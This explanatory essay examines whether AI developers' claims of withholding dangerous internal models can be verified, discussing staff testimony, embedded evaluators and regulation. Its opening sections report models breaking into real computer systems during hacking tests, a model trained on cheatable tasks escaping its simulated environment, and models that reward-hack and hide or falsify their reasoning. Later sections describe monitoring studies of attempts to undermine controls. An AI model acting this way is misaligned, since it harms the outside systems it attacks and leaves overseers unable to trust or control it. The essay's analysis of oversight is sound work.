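Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three similar cases, in which Claude models got into real computer systems during hacking tests. Anthropic had switched off the models' hacking safeguards so that the tests would measure their full ability. The models were told they had no internet access, but an error in an outside company's test environment had left them connected. Anthropic's preliminary view was that the models may have interpreted signs of the real internet as consistent with a simulation. It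 also found them willing to do harm to complete a narrow task. Anthropic's publicly released models have filters that block prohibited hacking, so a model may be less restricted during testing than after its release.

To study where such behaviour comes from, Anthropic also trained a model on 80 tasks that it could pass by cheating, then put it in simulations based partly on that summer's incidents. The model tended to break out of its simulated test environment and attack simulated outside systems. It behaved worse than the same model did before this training, and worse than several of Anthropic's public models. The result makes Anthropic's normal training look good, since that training tries to remove such tasks, but it also suggests that misconduct can begin well before a developer has to decide whether to release a model.

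### What the companies were holding back

Mills's report of 24 November drew on more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside the two companies. They said many employees no longer believed the strongest internal models could be released safely. In internal tests the models had been difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control.

The sources gave two main reasons. First, developers reward a model for passing tests, and a more capable model is better at earning the reward by cheating, which can include getting around safeguards. Second, researchers had relied on reading the reasoning a model writes out before it acts, but the most advanced models had sometimes hidden this reasoning entirely or written a misleading version of it.

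Some insiders thought researchers could fix this, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Another proposal was to keep the strongest models for internal use and sell only products built on them. Anthropic's August security product, built on Mythos 5, already worked similarly.

Neither company denied having a problem. OpenAI's spokesperson said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said the company might hold back "even when it costs us" and had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to allow more security work.

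It is harder to establish exactly what each company had held back since the summer, and why:

| Company | What it held back or paused | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Outside hacking tests of unreleased models, later resumed | The July and August incidents |
| Anthropic | Higher-risk training exercises, for several weeks or longer | The same incidents |
| Anthropic | The start of training for a recent model | Time for more security work |
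| Anthropic | A "research" version of Claude, used to prove the Riemann hypothesis | Struggle to make unreleased models safe enough, according to Mills's sources |
| OpenAI | Training of its most capable models, after Florida went to court in September | Time to add safeguards |
| OpenAI | Unreleased models, one of which helped to prove hundreds of mathematical results | The same struggle, according to Mills's sources |

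These explanations are much vaguer than the one Anthropic gave for withholding Mythos Preview. The mathematical results are good evidence that the models are capable, but they do not show that they are dangerous. In these explanations, neither company says how much harm a release would add or what would make a release acceptable, so outsiders have no condition to hold either company to.

### What a company gains from a model it does not sell

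A developer can use its best model to write code, run experiments and help build the next model. The most detailed evidence on how much this helps comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI.

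METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times. It also guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

If both figures are right, Anthropic now makes 12 months' worth of progress, at the old rate, every six months. Without AI's help it would make about seven:

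6 × (1 + 0.2) = 7.2 months

If Anthropic gave up AI in its own research, it would therefore lose nearly five months of progress every half-year. It would lose less by giving up only its unreleased models, because its staff could still use the models it sells. The estimated doubling is also uncertain. When METR measured Anthropic's progress on an index that included other developers' models, it found an acceleration of only 1.4 times.

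Withholding a model is weaker evidence that it is dangerous if the company still uses it internally. The company loses sales, but it keeps a tool that could help it get ahead of its competitors, who can't use the model or train on its answers. It can also get publicity from a model nobody can buy, as Anthropic did with the Riemann hypothesis.

A company makes a more convincing sacrifice when it restricts its own use of a model, since it gets little in return. Anthropic says that in 2026 it froze changes to its training exercises for about a month and moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Some of this would have made commercial sense anyway, because a company whose models are worth stealing needs good security. But the freeze is hard to explain as an attempt to keep a useful model away from rivals.

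### What staff testimony can show

Employees can know things about an unreleased model that the public cannot discover. Two who left drew particular attention in autumn 2026. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic in September and warned that AI could cause human extinction, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81*. He said neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had left by early October and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports. OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when necessary.

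Resigning can make an employee's criticism more credible if it means giving up a lot of money. Someone who would lose $3 million in pay and shares by leaving would be unlikely to do so just to criticise a company they thought was behaving well. But a person who already owns valuable shares, or has another job waiting, may lose very little, and what Coxon and Robinson gave up is not public knowledge.

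Both men also made broad criticisms. Extinction is a danger from AI in general, and a broken culture could still produce a safe model. Their resignations are therefore good evidence that two well-placed people were seriously worried, but not that any particular model was too dangerous to release. People who leave also lose access, so their knowledge soon goes out of date.

Mills's anonymous sources were talking about current models, which makes their evidence more relevant but harder to check. Readers can't tell how many of the sources had used the models. Some of those who described the debates worked outside the companies. Several may have been repeating the same test result or conversation, in which case two dozen sources would provide much less evidence than two dozen separate observations.

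The number of sources is also a poor guide to how many employees agree. If the two companies employed 10,000 people in total and only 2% thought the models were too dangerous to release, that would be 200 people, about eight times as many as Mills needed for her story.

However, the report is harder to dismiss as advertising than a company announcement, because its sources did not obviously benefit from what they said. Employees who own shares have a lot to lose if their company stops releasing its best models, and many sources said they feared that executives would put profits ahead of safety. Still, staff can overestimate the importance of their own work too.

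Some people also spoke under their own names while keeping their jobs. In September, Anthropic's head of alignment, who leads its work on making models behave as intended, wrote that development was "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe". He was more accountable than an anonymous source would be, but he was supporting an argument his chief executive had just published.

Test results would do more than further warnings to establish whether the models hide their reasoning. If they do, someone with access to the models should be able to show how often and under what conditions.

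### Examiners inside the companies

Both companies have begun to let in outsiders who could do this. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) argues that the company cannot publish all its evidence, because some would help malicious people and some is commercially sensitive. Anthropic therefore lets evaluators see the evidence and report their conclusions. Six METR staff have company equipment, office space and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

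In September Sam Altman promised outside evaluators "employee-like access" at OpenAI too. What the company announced on 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, was more limited:

| Examiner | What it examines | Access | Right to publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | The company's risk assessments | Employee-like, for six staff | Anthropic can require redactions but cannot veto a report |
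| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models secretly work against their developers | Selected public and unreleased models, for six staff over four months | Two reports; OpenAI can redact confidential evidence |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in the company's largest training run of one kind | Saved versions of the model, and records from training and monitoring | OpenAI can redact confidential information |
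| Transluce at OpenAI | How good OpenAI's own tests for deception and cheating are | A handful of models for six weeks, at least one of them internal-only | Nothing about internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | Embedded researchers using Goodfire's own software | Some findings; its main audience is OpenAI's researchers |

METR takes no payment for its assessments, although companies give it free use of their models. Donations fund it, and in August it announced commitments of around $71 million. Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, is also unpaid, but OpenAI covers its computing costs. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thought Goodfire's role looked a lot like contract work. He also cited a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and Goodfire had turned it down.

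The rules about talking to OpenAI's employees are especially restrictive. If an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance approaches Apollo's staff, Apollo must involve the company before any substantive conversation. Apollo can publish what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained to NPR that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI answered that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

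OpenAI cannot redact Apollo's findings merely because they are unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how redactions or refusals affected its conclusions. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a similar right for Transluce to report what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce's full findings, including anything it learns about internal-only models, will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will be better informed as a result, though the public will have to trust the board.

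### Whether examiners can contradict a company

METR has already shown that an examiner can challenge a reassuring claim. In an August report, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this statement with the private version of the report, which METR read. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and the company thought the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

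METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but METR thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. An outsider could not have made this criticism without seeing the private report.

The public still could not check most of METR's reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redacted information was confidential and could speed up other developers. That is a reasonable concern if a faster race is dangerous, but a company protecting its commercial lead would want the same redactions. The public therefore has to trust METR instead of Anthropic, which is an improvement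 only if METR is more trustworthy on the subject.

Gyges, in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026), argues that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic, and that the company can revoke its authority at any time. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to bank supervisors, who also work alongside a company's staff, but a bank cannot send its supervisor away, and that is the most important difference. Gyges, however, wrote before METR published its November reports, which are hard to reconcile with the idea that METR would simply endorse whatever Anthropic said.

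A danger claim is harder to refute than a safety claim. An examiner can refute a claim that a model is safe with one clear example of dangerous behaviour, but to refute a claim that it is too dangerous to release, the examiner has to show that the model cannot do the harmful thing or that people could do it about as well with other tools.

Transluce could not publicly refute such a claim about an internal-only model, because its agreement bars it from publishing those results. Apollo is better placed to do so. It is testing whether OpenAI's models have tried to undermine their controls during internal use, and whether monitors would detect the reasoning behind such an attempt. If it found no attempts, and found that monitors would detect that reasoning, this would be evidence against some of what Mills's sources described. It would not be much evidence about misuse by hackers, which Apollo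 is not studying.

METR's access at Anthropic is the most promising. An examiner with such access could run an unreleased model and an older one on the same code with the same budget, to see how much better the new one is at finding flaws. Project Glasswing's partners could have tried this with Mythos Preview, but outsiders cannot try it with a model that the company keeps entirely to itself. METR may also be able to compare companies, since Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave it access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). It might know if a rival were about to release an equally capable model, though it could have trouble saying so without revealing the rival's secrets.

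METR studies catastrophic risks, and donors may give it more money when those risks look serious. A METR report that a model was less dangerous than its developer claimed would therefore be more convincing than one that confirmed the danger. Readers would have more reason to check the evidence behind a confirmation, but redactions can prevent them from doing so.

### What the law requires

California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, including the risk that a model evades oversight. They must also send confidential summaries of their assessments of this risk to the state's Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they set. The law protects certain employees who report serious dangers, but it does not require government testing or give California the power to block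 a release.

SB 53 also bars developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. This covers exaggeration as well as false reassurance, so in principle California could penalise a company that invented a danger for publicity. But the law defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. A misleading claim about fake news or cloned voices would usually fall outside that definition. Bad faith would also be difficult to prove, because a company can always reply that its tests could not rule out the danger.

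The European Union has stronger powers over models on its market. Under the AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The EU's AI Office can evaluate such a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and the European Commission can require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it. These enforcement powers took effect in August 2026.

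The Act is weakest on internal use. Its recitals, which guide its interpretation, exempt a model that a company uses purely for internal processes, provided that these processes are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A company could argue that a model used only for research is exempt. A regulator might answer that the research produces the company's next product, or that a model that breaks into another company's computers affects people's rights. Until someone settles the question, a developer unsure of its duties has a reason to keep a model internal.

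The United States had no federal law of this kind in early December 2026. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares three proposals, all of which would set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models:

- **FRONTIER Act:** in its revised form, it sets no binding federal safety standards.
- **MONITOR Act:** a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model.
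- **SAFE AI Act:** government evaluators would work inside AI companies, and the government could require limits on how fast capabilities grow.

Requiring approval before release does little about a model that its developer never plans to release. It might even encourage internal use, since a company could avoid the wait for approval by keeping the model and selling only its results. The SAFE AI Act addresses internal models more directly. Evaluators inside the company could see unreleased models, and a limit on capabilities would apply whether or not a model was for sale. But the Act was still a discussion draft, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

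### Who can overrule the developer

Governments can already stop a release in some circumstances. The European Commission can do so under the AI Act, and in June 2026 the US government used export controls to make Anthropic switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5. A court could also order a company to stop a release, as the non-profit groups that sued five companies in November hoped. OpenAI said in 2024 that its board's safety committee can delay a release until the company has dealt with the committee's concerns.

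The embedded examiners have no such authority. If METR concluded that an internal model was too dangerous to run, it could warn Anthropic's leaders and publish its findings, subject to redactions, but Anthropic would decide whether to stop running the model.

Overruling a developer that withholds a model for bad reasons is harder still. Neither SB 53 nor the AI Act lets a government order a company to release a model because its danger claim was false. This limit has good reasons, since a mistaken order could not be reversed once people had copied the weights, and companies are normally free not to sell a product. But a hospital that needed the model to check its software could not appeal. It could ask the developer for access or wait for another company to release something similar.
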